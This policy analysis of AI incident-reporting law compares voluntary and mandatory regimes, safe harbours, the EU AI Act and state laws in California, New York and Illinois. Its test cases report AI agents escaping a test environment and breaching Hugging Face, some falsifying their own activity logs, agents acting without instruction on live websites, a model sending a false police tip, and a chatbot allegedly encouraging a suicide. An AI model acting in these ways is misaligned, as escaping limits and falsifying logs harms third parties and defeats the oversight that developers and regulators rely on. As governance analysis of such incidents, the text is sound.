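A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want these same facts. He gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised a delay of roughly two months. The dates would help another developer judge its own monitoring, but they would also help anyone trying to prove that Anthropic was too slow.

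Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that incident reporting could open companies to lawsuits, and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to succeed. He also warned that sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce information of little use. He preferred narrower reporting focused on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

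Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argued the opposite in the same article. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably. If it took part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and improved its product, it has documents to prove it was careful.

Her argument works for a company that acted on what it learned, but if a company reported a fault and didn't fix it, the same documents would show that it knew. Participation could even raise the standard expected of every developer, since a plaintiff could ask why a developer ignored a danger described in the shared database. That would be good for safety, but it would not reassure a cautious legal department.

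McGregor made a different commercial case to Bloomberg Government, saying that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. People trust aviation more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. A list of voluntary reports, like the AIID, could not supply such a rate for AI.

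Legal risk is not in itself a reason to favour voluntary reporting, because a voluntary report can be as damaging in court as a compulsory one, and the company could have avoided the risk by saying nothing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. They want broader legal duties, with the burden on companies reduced by measures such as confidentiality, short initial notices, and reports that combine incidents without naming the company.

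H.R. 9333, which McGregor praises for its voluntary starting points, contains no safe harbour. A report that describes a flaw but no harm may carry less legal risk for its author, but it could still show that a company knew of a defect before somebody got hurt. H.R. 9477 deals directly with the fear of lawsuits, and it makes reporting compulsory. Lawmakers could add similar protection to a voluntary programme, but they can also offer it in a mandatory one.

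The case for voluntary reporting is stronger for events that are hard to define precisely in law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and other early warning signs, and that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing them. The Forum represents companies that would be subject to those duties, but its concern is plausible, because if every odd result might have to be reported, staff have a reason to describe fewer results as odd.

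There is little evidence that the industry's own channels work. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, takes the opposite position from the Forum on near misses, recommending that they be reportable by law while safe harbours are piloted to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

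### What a safe harbour would cost

H.R. 9477 would broadly protect developers that submit reports. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. However, agencies could use a report to deal with a risk to national security or public safety, and Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. A developer would also remain liable for anything others could prove from independent information.

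If a designated model breaks into a small company's server without being instructed to, the developer must tell Commerce, but the bill does not require anyone to tell the company. If the company suspects something and sues, it cannot obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request or discovery. It can still demand the developer's ordinary logs and emails, because the protection does not cover records that already existed, but it would have difficulty learning that there is anything to ask for. A duty to notify injured parties would remove much of this difficulty without making the report public.

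The protection could also lead companies to put their most honest analysis in their reports to Commerce. A court may later see what a developer writes when it investigates a failure for its own purposes, but the findings are protected if the developer investigates solely for the report. Commerce might then receive better explanations, while injured people would have less evidence than they would without the law.

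Regulators would face a similar problem. Commerce could share a report with a consumer protection agency, but the agency would have to build any case from other evidence, and the developer could argue that the report had led investigators to that evidence. The rule against using reports "to regulate" a developer is even harder to apply. The bill allows reports to be used to prevent a risk to the public but not to regulate the company, and an order to withdraw a dangerous model does both. Courts would probably have to decide which provision prevails.

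Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such a law would make a safe harbour from liability more valuable to companies and more harmful to the people they injure. Nobody has yet measured how much more AI developers would disclose in return for a safe harbour, which is a good reason to pilot one before making it permanent, as GovAI advises.

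## How the European and US state reporting laws work, tested on real incidents

The European Union and three US states have passed laws requiring reports of some AI incidents. The AIID influenced these laws indirectly at most. California's SB 53 contains a finding that incident reporting systems help people monitor AI after its release, but the finding doesn't name any database. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice on the EU's reporting rules, names two OECD tools that the Commission wants to align with, the incidents monitor and the common reporting framework. The framework drew partly on the AIID's work, so some of the AIID's ideas may have reached the Commission that way.

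### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk" (Article 55). A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring, education, credit or policing.

A serious incident, in the Act's definition, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

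- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not count, because one of these results must actually occur.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of laws that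 protect individuals.

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. These rules for what happens after a report arrives are one of the Act's better features, because many proposals for AI incident reporting don't cover that stage.

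Under its published text, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so companies should check whether that date still applies. The Commission's guidance was due under the Act by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The draft's definitions and examples could change in the final version.

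Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow and which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists the Code's deadlines:

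- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the five-day category matters a great deal when AI agents attack computer systems.

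The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The provider sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The final report must give the root cause and any related patterns, which can include near-miss data. The Code therefore covers near-miss data only after a serious incident. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

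### Three similar state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same scope and definitions. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the states coordinated them. All three laws apply to frontier developers, which in California and New York means companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

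The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats any of these events as a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
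- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few things listed in the law, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

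New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. The original act was different, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely tracks California's law in many respects. The consultancy KPMG gives the same main triggers for all three states. The table's deadlines for Illinois come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which describes the bill before Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

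| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same definition | A similar definition |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious physical injury may be imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
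| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Every frontier developer in New York must report incidents, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face these fines if they fail to.

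Illinois goes further than California and New York in checking what companies report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, and that it also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

Reports under the California and New York laws can be very short. They must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Developers may add information later but do not have to. Reports that followed CSET's list of nine components or the EU's Code of Practice would be far more detailed.

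In both states, members of the public can use the same reporting mechanisms as developers. This resembles CSET's hybrid scheme, except that they will rarely know whether an event meets the definition. Little of what the states learn will reach the AIID, because the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The states will publish only annual summaries that combine the incidents and leave out names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

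### The breach of Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and let outside researchers investigate part of it.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office, who said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

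Most of this result follows from the definition. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody reported one. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the attack would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

The provision on deception is less clear. According to Mission Local, some agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. They did so during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one tested cybersecurity skills. The state could therefore have asked whether the agents' conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The answer is debatable, and the statement from the Office of Emergency Services does not address it.

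If New York's law had been in force, it probably would not have required a report either. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to reportable events.

Large developers in California must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI could mention the breach in these summaries, but they are a poor substitute for an incident report.

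GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities but doesn't name the legal provision, which was probably Article 55. Under the Code of Practice, providers must report serious cyberattacks within five days even if nobody is hurt, and the obligations cover a model's whole life, including before release. Article 73 fits badly because it covers high-risk systems already on the EU market, and these agents were in an internal test.

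SB 53 did not cover several similar incidents either, including unauthorised access by agents from Anthropic and Meta. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer and colleagues (2026), describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. The state had no right to a report on the summer's best-known AI failure, even though it was that kind of evidence.

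### Harm linked to a companion chatbot

In a case more typical of the AIID, a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and the family sues, alleging that the chatbot encouraged it. The AIID accepts allegations, so it could record this case from a news story about the lawsuit.

Probably none of the three state laws would require a report. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model is not a frontier developer unless it has also trained a frontier model. Even if the company had trained one, a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, since SB 53 does not define "loss of control". But the phrase more naturally describes a model that its operators can no longer direct or stop than one that gives terrible advice. The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical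 safety incidents, so it would not change the result. California has separate laws on companion chatbots and children, so the company may have other obligations there.

The EU's rules come closer to covering this case. A death is clearly a serious incident, but Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot was a high-risk system, and general companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 could apply if the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk. The model's provider would then have ten days to report the death once it had reason to suspect a link between the model and the death.

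The provider might not hear about the death, though, because the chatbot company has the conversations and the contact with the family. The model's provider may see only requests from a business customer. If the chatbot ran on a small model that anyone can download, there might be no provider with a duty under Article 55.

Article 73 would work better for the Arkansas home-care algorithm that Hoffmann describes. In Europe, a system that helps decide who receives public benefits is high-risk, and wrongly cutting a disabled person's care could seriously harm their health. But the reporting deadline starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and in Arkansas it took a lawsuit to make them aware.

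### Proposals to widen the duties

The Hugging Face breach changed some positions quickly. By late August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, GovAI made seven recommendations for the EU and US state rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
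3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would do the most to make an event like the Hugging Face breach reportable. SB 53 already covers some internal use, so the larger obstacle is its requirement for death, injury or catastrophic damage. Lawmakers would have to change that requirement as well as add the word "evaluation".

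OpenAI's voluntary investigation shows why GovAI wants independent investigations. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examining 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, both of which a regulator would want to know.

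Better tracing would also help outsiders. Epoch AI had not verified whose model was behind the attempted exploits on its website (incident 1828). A victim in that position cannot tell which developer to contact, and the developer may not know it has anything to report.

GovAI's recommendations concern frontier developers and would do little about the chatbot case. Matias and Zhang (2026) address that gap in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab about New York's law. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of the danger from an AI agent, and that the law should also consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

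They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer of a model to the companies that build products with it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens to the models after release. Under this approach, the chatbot company would itself have to report the teenager's death.

The drawback is that many more companies would have to decide what counts as an incident. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards for AI incidents exist and want New York to develop them, along with systems that make reporting cheaper. They give the RAISE Act too much credit for requiring regular audits, since the amended law does not require independent ones.

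Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the 2024 voluntary reporting bill, has proposed a national rule for frontier developers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident but removes the condition about death or injury from two of its parts. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a frontier model. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a loss of control.

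Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

In exchange, states could no longer impose their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how companies use AI, so they could write rules for companion chatbots.

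On reporting alone, this looks like a good trade, because the national definition is broader than the states' and the national deadline is at least as short. But states could no longer correct the definition if it also turned out to miss something important.

### A federal demand and voluntary practices

The White House began setting up a process for disclosing AI incidents without waiting for Congress. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Days later, Hoefer reports, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

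The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed but voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The White House had demanded that developers report incidents at once, but officials were still designing the process. Congress had passed no general duty to disclose such incidents, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report one.

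The guidance still usefully defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both appear to fit. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an outsider's malicious instructions, because these are closer to ordinary cyberattacks.

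The agencies define near misses separately, as events that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident, and developers can report these too. The agencies also recommend tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and root-cause analysis. GovAI had asked for much of this a month earlier, but wanted the law to require it.

California may turn some of these ideas into law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, presents recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent oversight and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. It gives no new definition of a reportable incident and no new deadline. Until legislators agree on these, SB 53's threshold remains in place, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face could again go unreported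 to the state.
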